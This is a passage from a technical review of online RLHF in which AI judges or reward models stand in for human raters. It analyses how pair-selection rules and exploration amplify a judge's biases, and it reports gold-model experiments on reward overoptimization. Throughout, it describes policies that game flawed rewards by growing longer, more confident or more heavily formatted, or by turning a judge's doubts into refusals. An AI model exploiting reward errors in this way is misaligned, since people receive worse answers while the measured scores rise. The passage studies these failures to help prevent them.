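- δ(Z) is the judge's discrepancy on that comparison, as defined earlier (its preference probability minus people's).
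- ν is the calibration distribution, the mix of comparisons on which a developer checked the judge against people.
- ξ is the acquired distribution, the mix that the learner selects for labelling.
- ω(Z) is the frequency of Z under ξ divided by its frequency under ν.

The bias that reaches the fitted reward is the average of δ(Z) · X(Z), which is b_ν under the calibration distribution and b_ξ under the acquired one. The two are related by

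b_ξ = b_ν + E_ν[(ω(Z) − 1) · δ(Z) · X(Z)],

where E_ν is the average under ν. The last term shows how acquisition reweights the judge's errors. It is zero if the learner keeps the calibration mix. The identity needs no model of how the judge errs, only that the calibration distribution can produce every comparison the learner might select.

Suppose the only feature is length, and every pair lists the longer response first, with X = 1. People don't care about length, but the judge likes it in advice and dislikes it in factual answers:

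| | Advice | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| People choose the longer response | 50% | 50% |
| The judge chooses the longer response | 70% | 30% |
| Discrepancy δ | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Share of calibration pairs | 50% | 50% |
| Share of acquired pairs | 90% | 10% |
| Ratio ω | 1.8 | 0.2 |

On the calibration pairs, the judge chooses the longer response half the time overall, as people do, because its two errors cancel, and b_ν = 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0. The learner then selects mostly advice, perhaps because answers to those prompts vary more and their labels seem more informative. The last term of the identity becomes 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.8) × (−0.2) = 0.16, so b_ξ is 0.16.

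The error in the fitted weight equals this bias divided by the average slope of the logistic curve between the correct weight and the fitted one. Here the slope is about 0.24, so the learner gives length a weight of 0.66 instead of the correct value, zero. At η = 0.1, this error multiplies the odds of the longer response by about 760.

Ordinary calibration would not rule this out. It requires only that the judge's stated probabilities be right on average at each level of confidence, and Du and colleagues point out that errors can still correlate with a feature such as length.

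The example depends on a simple reward model with one weight for length, which can't represent a judge whose preference for length depends on the type of question. A more flexible model would learn both tendencies and, given enough labels on each type, would match the judge's own reward whatever the mix of question types. Pair selection would still determine which of the judge's errors the flexible model learns first, but in the simple model it also determines which error remains.

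### Rules for choosing pairs

Most online training draws both responses from the current policy and relies on the policy's randomness for variety. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) calls this passive sampling and describes it as inefficient. Other sampling rules are designed to select informative pairs, and they expose a stand-in's errors in different ways.

**Optimism bonuses.** *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the XPO algorithm adds optimism to DPO. XPO compares a response from the current policy with one from π_0, and adds a penalty to the DPO loss based on the probability of the responses from π_0. This moves probability toward less familiar responses.

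Zhang and colleagues instead add a bonus based on past comparisons. For responses a and b, let m be the reward difference implied by the policy, and let u be the learner's uncertainty about that difference. The bonus is the average of σ(m + u), with a drawn from the policy and b from a second policy used for sampling. The uncertainty is

u = γ · √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ).

Here ψ is the difference between the two responses' features, V accumulates the feature differences of all earlier pairs, and γ sets the scale. After n comparisons along one direction, u shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

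In the three-response example, a learner that added an uncertainty of 1 to the third response's score would treat that response as worth 2. It would then give that response 52% of the time in the first round and collect about 490 comparisons with the first response, instead of 37. Human labels would correct the score almost immediately, but the stand-in's labels would confirm it. The uncertainty would still shrink, because u measures doubt about the stand-in's next label rather than a person's.

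Optimism can also lead the learner to outputs where the stand-in is least reliable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward signals as highly unreliable and trivial to exploit once optimization reaches weakly covered regions. The gaps in the learner's data are likely to overlap with those in the stand-in's training data when both datasets consist mainly of ordinary model outputs, though they needn't match.

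**Disagreement between heads.** A learner can train several reward heads (separate output layers) on the same labels and select pairs on which the heads disagree. Asghari and colleagues use such a rule. Unlike optimism, this rule also selects responses that are probably bad, so it can collect labels on responses that the stand-in underrates. But all the heads learn from the same labeller. They may disagree about the third response at first, but after enough stand-in labels they will all give it a score near 2. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) makes a similar point about ensembles of reward models, which reduce the exploitation of reward errors but don't remove it, partly because the members share errors.

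Dong and colleagues pair the responses that the stand-in scores best and worst out of 16, to make the two as different as possible. The stand-in's errors can then enter the data both through which responses are paired and through which one is labeled better.

In the three-response example, a random pair from π_0 includes the third response about 2% of the time. A set of 16 includes it about 15% of the time, and the stand-in ranks it best whenever it appears. So even before the policy changes, the stand-in agrees with people on only 85% of the selected pairs, compared with 96% of random pairs of different responses. If people labelled the selected pairs, the same rule would be a good way to find errors, because it selects the responses that the stand-in rates most highly.

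### Whether exploration causes the harm

Any learner whose stand-in regret per round goes to zero approaches π_L, and its human regret per round approaches the same value, however it chose its pairs. Exploration determines only how quickly the learner gets there and which policies it passes through on the way.

Speed still matters to people over a limited number of rounds. Suppose two learners start at π_0 in the three-response example at η = 0.25. One jumps to π_L after 100 rounds, and the other hasn't moved after 1,000. Their regret over the 1,000 rounds is:

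| Learner | Stand-in regret | Human regret |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to π_L after 100 rounds | About 49 | About 1,270 |
| Stays at π_0 | About 493 | About 340 |

The learner that does better by the stand-in's measure is much worse for people. At η = 1 that learner is instead better for people, because π_L is then better for them than π_0 and faster learning helps.

A passive learner may never find a rare error. In the earlier one-in-a-million example, the stand-in gives the rare bad response 3.8 and people give it 0. A passive learner that scores the unseen response 0 has at least a 90% chance of not drawing it in 100,000 responses, and people lose almost nothing. An optimistic learner that allows for rewards up to 4 would try the response, receive labels consistent with 3.8, and end up losing about 2.4 per round by human ratings.

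Nan and colleagues show how long a learner can miss a response. They study INPO, an algorithm that trains a policy to win comparisons against its own current version, and construct a problem in which it hardly improves. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the policy stays a fixed distance from the optimum as long as the total number of samples is below about

(δ/4) · e^(1/(4η)).

For δ = 0.1, that is about 6,700 samples at η = 0.02 and 1.8 billion at η = 0.01. At η = 0.1, the formula gives less than one sample, so the result doesn't restrict training.

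Such a delay helps people if the stand-in overrates the rare response, but if the response is as good as its score suggests, people lose its value. The stand-in's labels look the same in both cases, so a developer can't use them to decide whether to explore less. Passive sampling also doesn't protect against common errors. Almost every pair contains a longer and a shorter response, so a learner will pick up any bias the stand-in has toward length, even without active exploration.

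In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, more exploration did no obvious harm. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds on labels from a reward model, with and without their exploration bonus. The bonus spread the comparisons over more directions in feature space and raised the average score the same reward model gave to responses on AlpacaEval prompts from −0.02 to 0.66. Accuracy on four tests with known answers was 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points higher with the bonus, though some differences are within the reported error. These tests measure knowledge and reasoning, so they could miss a drift in style that people dislike.

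More exploration did not always raise the stand-in's score. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the weight on the exploration bonus from its best setting, the average score fell to −1.33.

### The same search with a judge and with an oracle

An experiment can separate the labeller's effect from that of exploration by changing the labeller and keeping the search method fixed. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) did this on a small scale in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*. Their method searches for the best instruction to give a language model without changing the model's weights. It is a dueling bandit, an algorithm that learns which option is best by comparing two at a time.

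Each round works as follows:

1. For each pair of instructions, draw a random win probability that is plausible given the results so far.
2. Take the instruction that wins the most of these simulated contests. Only instructions that could still be the best are eligible.
3. Make a second random draw to choose an opponent that it hasn't clearly beaten.
4. Run both instructions on the same questions, have the judge compare the outputs, and record the wins.

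Wu and colleagues gave the algorithm 20 instructions for each of three reasoning tasks. Llama 3.3 70B judged the outputs in one version, and in the other an oracle always chose the instruction with the higher true accuracy. The table also shows how often the judge picked the correct answer when two instructions led to different answers.

| Task | Judge's accuracy | True rank of the leading instruction, with the judge | With the oracle |
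|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 89% | Reaches 2 | 1 by round 4 |
| Working out who is lying | 85% | Approaches 2.5 | 1 by round 4 |
| Recognizing geometric shapes | 59% | Stays between 6 and 8 | 1 by round 4 |

The exploration rule and the instructions were the same in both versions, so the labeller accounts for the difference. Some of that difference is noise rather than bias. The oracle has no noise, but even a perfect judge of individual answers would sometimes prefer the worse instruction, because a worse instruction can do better on a particular question. Random noise would average out over more rounds, so the lack of steady improvement in the leader's rank on the geometric task suggests a systematic error. Noise could also explain it, though, because a judge with 59% accuracy would need many comparisons to separate similar instructions.

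A more accurate judge improved the search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the correct answer 87% of the time on the geometric task. With it as the judge, the search found better instructions than a competing method at every budget tested, which it had not done with Llama.

Wu and colleagues also kept the judge fixed and compared exploration rules on questions from MS MARCO, a dataset of search queries. For questions that asked for a description, their rule's leading instruction scored 4.52 out of 5 after five rounds and 4.61 after 15, while random selection reached 4.48 after 15. Better exploration needed fewer comparisons, as the theory predicts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm optimizes for quality as measured by the judge, and so may favour stylistic patterns that the judge rates highly.

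The full method can also pass the judge's preferences on to new candidates, because it periodically rewrites the leading instruction to create them. In practice, compared with using a fixed set of instructions, rewriting significantly improved results on 8 of 16 reasoning tasks and worsened none.

### Length bias in online training

In 2024, Dong and colleagues compared stand-ins in an RLHF loop by training the same 8-billion-parameter model with UltraRM-13B, with their own reward model, and with the same reward model with a penalty of 0.001 points per character. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both use a language model to judge responses, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores include a correction for length.

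| Stand-in | Correlation of reward with length | Average response length | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B | 0.19 | 745 | 20.7 | 24.3 |
| Dong and colleagues' model | 0.06 | 656 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| The same, with a length penalty | Not reported | 382 | 38.1 | 22.1 |

Training with the reward model that had the stronger length correlation led to longer responses, but the two reward models also differ in size and training data. The penalty is a cleaner test because it changes only one term. It cut average length by 42%, so even a correlation of 0.06 was associated with a large effect on the trained policy.

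Part of the reason may be that Dong and colleagues paired the best and worst of 16 responses, which can amplify a weak length bias. If rewards for a prompt are roughly normal, those two responses differ by about 3.5 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.1 for two random responses. If length also rises linearly with reward, a correlation of 0.06 between them makes the best response about 0.21 standard deviations longer than the worst. When the stand-in labels random pairs, the same gap requires a correlation of 0.19, about three times as large.

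It's less clear which policy people would prefer. The penalty raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 6.8 points but lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7. Dong and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard itself favours long answers.

They also noticed that training loss was lower with UltraRM-13B, and suggest that its labels were more consistent and easier to learn. But the policy trained with it scored lower on both tests than the one trained with their unpenalized model. As an example, they say the reward model may favour code with many comments, even though people find the comments useless.

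In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found a similar drift with a different model and stand-in. They trained Mistral 7B for four rounds of 5,000 prompts, using labels from PairRM, a small pairwise preference model. Average response length on AlpacaEval 2 was 901 characters before preference training, 1,409 after an initial round of offline DPO, and 1,709 after the online rounds. Offline training therefore added more length than the online rounds did. When the policy labelled its own responses using the reward implied by DPO, average length reached 2,412 characters.

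GPT-4o identified the most prominent qualities in the responses, such as clarity or vividness, and their distribution also moved away from the initial DPO model's. With both labelling methods, the policy's implied preferences agreed less with human labels on harmlessness and honesty as training continued.

A length penalty modelled on that of Dong and colleagues shortened the average response only from 1,709 to 1,689 characters and slightly lowered the length-controlled win rate. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues drew only two responses per prompt, so the penalty could reverse a close decision, but there was no larger set from which to select a short, good answer.

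When a penalty blocks one way of scoring well on a reward model, optimization can push the policy toward another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model directly on the scores of a fixed Skywork reward model. A length penalty made the responses shorter, as intended, but the policy also became more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The pattern appeared across four repetitions of each setting.

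### From a tendency to a rule

A trained policy can have a stronger bias than the stand-in used to train it. Suppose a judge prefers answers with bold headings 55% of the time, all else being equal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a reward difference of 0.2. If π_0 uses headings half the time, the optimal policy uses them 88% of the time at η = 0.1 and 98% at η = 0.05. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports this kind of change in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which wrote longer answers with more bold text and more paragraphs after DPO on labels from an unmodified reward model.

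*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* reports a similar change when a language-model judge supplies the reward. A graded preference in the judge becomes a rule in the trained model, and a doubt shared by several judges can become a refusal to answer. Exploits tied to a form of answer carry over to new prompts, while those tied to a particular answer stay within the training set. The longer answers, headings and confident tone in the experiments above are all forms, so a policy can learn them on one prompt and use them on any other.

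A judge from another model family may accept the same exploits. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied models that trained on their own competing answers (self-play), with judges that had no reference answer to check against. The models' answers became more convincing but not more correct, and the judges' errors transferred across model families.

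## What fresh labels repair, measured against a gold reward model

In online RLHF, the policy's new responses are labelled and the reward model is refitted, which should correct scores that are too high. Testing this with people would take many judgements, because raters would have to label every new batch and also assess whether each version of the policy had improved. Researchers have therefore tested it with a large reward model in place of human raters.

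### The gold-model design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design that later work follows:

1. Choose a large reward model and treat its scores as the truth. This is the gold reward model.
2. Draw pairs of responses from the initial policy and have the gold model label each pair.
3. Fit a smaller reward model to those labels.
4. Optimize a policy against the fitted model alone.
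5. Along the way, score the policy's responses with both models, and plot the two averages against the KL divergence from the initial policy.

As optimization continues, the fitted model's score generally keeps rising. The gold score rises at first, then levels off or falls, and this fall is called overoptimization.

The two curves are averages of r̂ and r_L, and the gap between them is the estimation error on the policy's current responses. Because the design never uses the human reward r_H, it cannot detect the gold model's bias.

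Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They always labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, because sampling the labels at random had given noisier results. Scores are in standard deviations of the gold reward, with the initial policy at zero.

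Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the gold model is larger than the fitted ones to imitate how human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. They reproduced the design with open models. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, trained on human preferences, and their fitted models had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs they mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement between human annotators, who typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. The mislabelling does not imitate a bias that annotators share.

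An example from Gao and colleagues shows what the design can and cannot detect. They gave a policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used the fitted reward model for best-of-n sampling.

| Samples | Chosen answer | Fitted score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | An explanation of potholes | 0.95 | 0.55 |

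The tornado shows up as a failure because the gold model scores it far below the sponge. The pothole counts as a success because the gold model scores it above the sponge, even though the sponge is the right answer. Scores on single questions are erratic, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

### How the gold score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. Then

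best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d).

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back. Their values depend on the method, the size of the fitted model and the number of labels. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
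| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain has gone | 4 times the peak's | About 7.4 times the peak's |

If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, for example, the gold score peaks at 1, where d = 2 and the KL is 4. Reaching that KL takes about 147 samples, because the KL of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score falls to 0.95 with 1,000 samples and to 0.66 with 60,000, while the fitted score keeps rising. For reinforcement learning, if α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 at a KL of about 7.4 and falls back to zero at a KL of about 55.

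Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second formula also extends to methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model. Using GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold scores, the paper found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

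Why does the gold score fall at all? Suppose the fitted score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting on the fitted score would then partly select for noise, and the share of the apparent gain that was real would be

variance of the gold score / (variance of the gold score + variance of the noise).

If the gold reward and the independent noise had equal variances, half of the gain in the fitted model's score would be real, though this could fail if the noise were heavy-tailed. The noise can explain why the gold curve lies below the fitted one, but not why it turns down, since half of a growing gain still grows. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to responses outside the fitted model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They link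 the independent noise to α and the failures on unfamiliar responses to β.

Larger fitted models did better. In reinforcement learning, β fell smoothly with size while α hardly changed, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. A KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

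More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, fitted models of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training longer on the same comparisons did not make up for the shortage. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

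### Four rounds of labelling

All of these labels came from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues did not run a loop with fresh labels, but they used their formula to predict what one would do. Suppose training covers the distance d in k rounds of d/k each, with new labels before every round, and suppose that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. Each round then contributes (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)), and the total is

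R(d) = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k).

Splitting the same total distance into k rounds raises the gold score by β · d · log k compared with a single round. With the illustrative values above, four rounds raise it from 1.36 to 3.24. Iteration doesn't change α, so in this account it reduces the failures on unfamiliar responses but not the loss to independent noise. The formula can't be right for very large k, because the gold score would grow without limit as the rounds got smaller.

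Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop. Their gold model was the one that Coste and colleagues used. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the fitted reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the pairs, and a newly fitted reward model guided 6,000 steps of PPO. Wolf and colleagues repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four. They scored the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions, and varied three parts of the loop:

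- **Labels:** fit the reward model to the newest batch only, to all batches pooled, or to a sample from all batches that is no larger than one batch.
- **Reward models:** use the newest one only, or combine it with those from earlier rounds.
- **Starting policy:** restart each round from the initial model, continue from the last policy, or start from a point between the last policy and its own starting point, by averaging their weights.

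With all the labels pooled and the policy restarted each time, the gap between the fitted and gold scores narrowed with every round, and the gold score at a given KL rose. For most configurations, the improvement leveled off after about three rounds. Some overoptimization remained in every configuration after the fourth round.

Policies trained on the first reward model fell to negative gold scores once their KL passed about 200, which made them worse than where they began. In the comparison of ways to use the labels, all the fourth-round policies kept positive scores even at high KL. The number of labels may explain much of this difference. The first reward model was trained on 1,000 comparisons, which is below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues observed, though their models and data were different.

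Pooling the labels worked best, with the clearest advantage at a KL of 50 to 200. By the fourth round, the pooled data held 4,000 comparisons, against 1,000 for the other two options, so this result is mainly evidence for having more labels. But the reward model fitted to only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first reward model, which was fitted to just as many, so labels on the policy's recent responses were more useful than the same number on the initial policy's responses. Combining reward models from several rounds helped little with the small models and more with the larger ones.

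The fitted and gold reward models can give similar average scores but disagree about the highest-scoring responses, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of their scores, after rescaling each to the same mean and variance. In each round, the distance between the distributions shrank at first, then grew again at high KL. This measure can still miss errors, because two models can produce the same distribution of scores while giving the high ones to different responses.

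### Policies that do not recover

The starting policy determined whether later rounds could undo the damage from the first. Restarting from the initial model was robust, but it discarded whatever the previous policy had learned. Policies that continued from the last one overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. A loop that sampled its labels in the same way but restarted the policy improved every time. When the weights were averaged, mean performance improved steadily, but the seeds that had gone furthest wrong did not recover.

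Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had become less varied. Fresh labels only cover responses that the policy still gives. If an overoptimized policy has almost stopped giving good responses, the labels show only which of two bad responses is better. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, greedy sampling avoids this problem by using a KL penalty and drawing one response in each pair from the initial policy. In the experiment, both responses came from the current policy, and the KL coefficient was 0.0001, far too small to keep a policy close to its starting point.

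These results fit only part of Gao and colleagues' prediction. Iteration did reduce overoptimization, but the loops in which distances add up across rounds, as their formula assumes, were the ones that failed to recover. Each round in those loops continued well past its peak gold reward, and the next round started from the damaged policy. The loop that worked best returned to zero distance every round, so the formula doesn't describe it.

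### Old labels, new labels and small reward models

A fitted reward model can be wrong about a policy's current responses because it has too few labels, or because it gives too much weight to responses the policy has become less likely to produce. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) separates these causes by refitting the reward model on the existing labels, weighting each comparison by how much more likely its responses have become under the current policy. The refitted model was more accurate on the current policy's responses, and training reached a higher final reward, whereas ordinary PPO stalled. Some of the benefit of new labels therefore comes from shifting the fit toward the current policy's responses. However, reweighting cannot add weight to a response that appears in no old comparison.

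Sampling new responses also helps. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared training on a fixed dataset with training on responses drawn from the current policy, using a gold preference model as ground truth. Both methods eventually overoptimized, but online training reached higher peak performance on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence.

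Fresh labels can fail to repair a reward model even when every label is correct. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a small example in which a response is a point in ten-dimensional space and the true reward is a narrow peak. The reward model was a small neural network that learned from exact ratings of the policy's last 50 samples. Each round added five new samples, so each rating dropped out after ten rounds. Over 4,000 rounds, the policy moved toward the peak and then drifted away.

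The policy and the reward model affect each other in a loop. The policy shifts toward outputs that the reward model overrates, the new data come from those outputs, and refitting the reward model to them changes its scores elsewhere. If the reward model is too simple to match the true reward everywhere, fixing one error may create another. Gauthier and colleagues found this failure especially likely when the reward model had too little capacity, and a larger network reduced it. Their result may also explain why pooling helped Wolf and colleagues, since keeping the old labels in the training data limits how far the reward model can drift from them.

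One proposed correction lowers a response's score if refitting the reward model on that response would lower it, and raises the score if refitting would raise it. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy and a language model as the labeller, one version of the corrected method beat ordinary iteration by 440 answers to 256, with 121 ties. But that version, unlike ordinary iteration, could use the labeller to choose among candidate responses. A version without this access won by 242 to 201, with 374 ties.

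### How much reward a number of labels can support

The experiments so far leave open how the best attainable gold score grows with the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give an answer. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain grows roughly like

√(min(log M, K)).

Their model is deliberately simple. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The learner sees the labels on M pairs, then the prompt, and picks a relevant response. The initial policy chooses without knowing anything about the rewards, so its average reward is μ. Let Δ be the learner's average gain over μ. Then

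Δ ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by the budget and once by the labels.

**The KL budget.** For any quantity f, the average of f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f. Let f be t times the chosen response's reward above μ, for some positive number t. Under the initial policy this reward is normal, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Hence t · Δ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

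Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t. The best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives Δ ≤ σ · √(2K).

**The labels.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels reveal nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The learner therefore can't do better than someone who knew the exact reward of every compared response and took the best relevant one, or gained nothing if all were below average. Call that person's gain Z. The average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2), since a maximum is no larger than a sum. Taking logarithms gives

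Δ ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and the best t now gives Δ ≤ σ · √(2 · log(1 + 2pM)).

Adding labels raises this ceiling slowly. With p = 0.01, the ceiling is 2.9σ for 3,000 comparisons, 3.6σ for 30,000 and 4.2σ for 300,000, so a hundredfold increase in labels raises it by less than 50%.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a learner can achieve a gain within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound when M and K are large. The learner compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, ranks them, and picks the best relevant one from as large a random subset as the budget allows. The same result holds with random Bradley-Terry labels.

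The theorem's ceiling on the gold score stops rising once K passes log(1 + 2pM), but the theorem doesn't predict that the score will fall. In the theorem's setting, a learner that scored each response at its expected reward given the labels would never overoptimize, because its scores would be right on average for whatever it chose. The gold score falls in the experiments because the fitted reward models don't score responses this way and are too confident about responses unlike those in their data.

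The experiment was larger than its predecessors. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts from Arena, and the fitted models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of ten dataset sizes from 600 comparisons upward, Aouad and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score. They then fitted curves with two free parameters to the ten peaks. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains:

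| Fitted model | Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Higher score wins | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Random draws | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Random draws | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The data rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish √(log M) from log M much less clearly, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. The difference was not statistically significant for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but it favoured √(log M) for the larger models trained on noiseless labels. Reweighting the sampled responses by the formula for the optimal policy, instead of keeping the best one, gave similar results.

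The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow like log(pM). A smaller budget wastes labels, and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, the KL is about log n − 1, so this means raising the number of samples in proportion to the number of labels. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, that is roughly 8,000 samples. However, nobody knows p for real text, and finding the peaks in the experiment required gold scores.

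The rule is also hard to apply to policy training. For the 4,000 comparisons that Wolf and colleagues pooled, log M is 8.3, yet the advantage of pooling was clearest at a KL of 50 to 200. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human labels to future work.

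Their theorem also leaves out exploration. It assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, whereas an online learner uses earlier labels to choose the next pair. Using earlier labels can help a great deal in the simple model. With one prompt, where every response is relevant and the higher reward always wins, a knockout tournament with 300,000 comparisons finds the best of 300,001 responses, about 4.6σ above average. Comparing every pair finds the best of only 774, about 3.2σ above average. The knockout still can't exceed the ceiling set by the labels, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The theorem also doesn't cover real text, where similar responses have similar rewards and a label is therefore informative about responses outside the pair.

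### When the gold model is a biased stand-in

Fresh labels correct the reward model where its scores differ from the labeller's on responses that the policy has started to give. They work best when training also uses the old labels, the reward model is large enough to fit old and new labels together, and training starts from a policy that still produces good responses. All of this evidence concerns distance from the gold model.

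Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their setting does not capture a further source of overoptimization, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. In *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a forum post about the paper, leogao suggests that this mismatch may account for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective. The discussion under the post distinguishes three gaps. A reward model is less reliable on responses unlike its training data, it doesn't capture even that data perfectly, and the data may not reflect what people intended. New labels from the same source can narrow the first two.

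If the gold model is itself a biased stand-in, a loop that closes the gap completely produces the stand-in's optimal policy π_L, which has a human loss of η · KL(π_L, π_H) per round. In a gold-model experiment on the earlier example with three responses, at η = 0.25, fresh labels would raise the learner's score for the third response, which people like least, from 1 to the gold model's 2.

| Policy | Average fitted score | Average gold score | Average human reward |
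|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Optimized before the correction | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Optimized after the correction | 1.51 | 1.51 | −0.04 |

An experimenter would see only the fitted and gold scores. The small gap between them closes, and the gold score rises by half. But human reward drops from 0.94 to below zero over the same step, because the policy now gives the third response about half the time.

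## What an experiment shows when a model also grades the result

In a gold-model experiment, one model both labels the comparisons and grades the trained policy. Other experiments use a second model or people to grade the policy. The table shows which conclusions each choice of grader can support when a model supplies the labels.

| Grader | What a good result supports | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
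| The labelling model | The method learns this labeller's preferences | Any bias of the labeller |
| A different model | The improvement isn't specific to one labeller | Errors that both models make |
| People | These raters prefer the trained policy's responses | How much better a policy trained on human labels would be |

### One model labels and grades

Asghari and colleagues used their Gemini 1.5 Pro reward model both to label responses from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and to grade the result. Besides the 200,000 training prompts, they kept 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation. Their exploring algorithm repeats these steps:

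1. Take 64 prompts and have the current policy write 16 responses to each.
2. For every pair of responses to a prompt, have an ensemble of 100 small output heads on the fitted reward model predict which response will win.
3. Send the labeller the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.
4. Update the reward model and the ensemble on the labeller's picks, then update the policy.

One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The rule for choosing pairs selected "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing.

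The labeller graded each policy by comparing its responses with the starting policy's on the last 1,000 prompts. The win rate is the average probability the labeller assigns to the trained policy's response being preferred. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the exploring algorithm matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Exploration accounts for only part of this tenfold gain, because online training without the ensemble also did much better than offline training.

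The much-quoted 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

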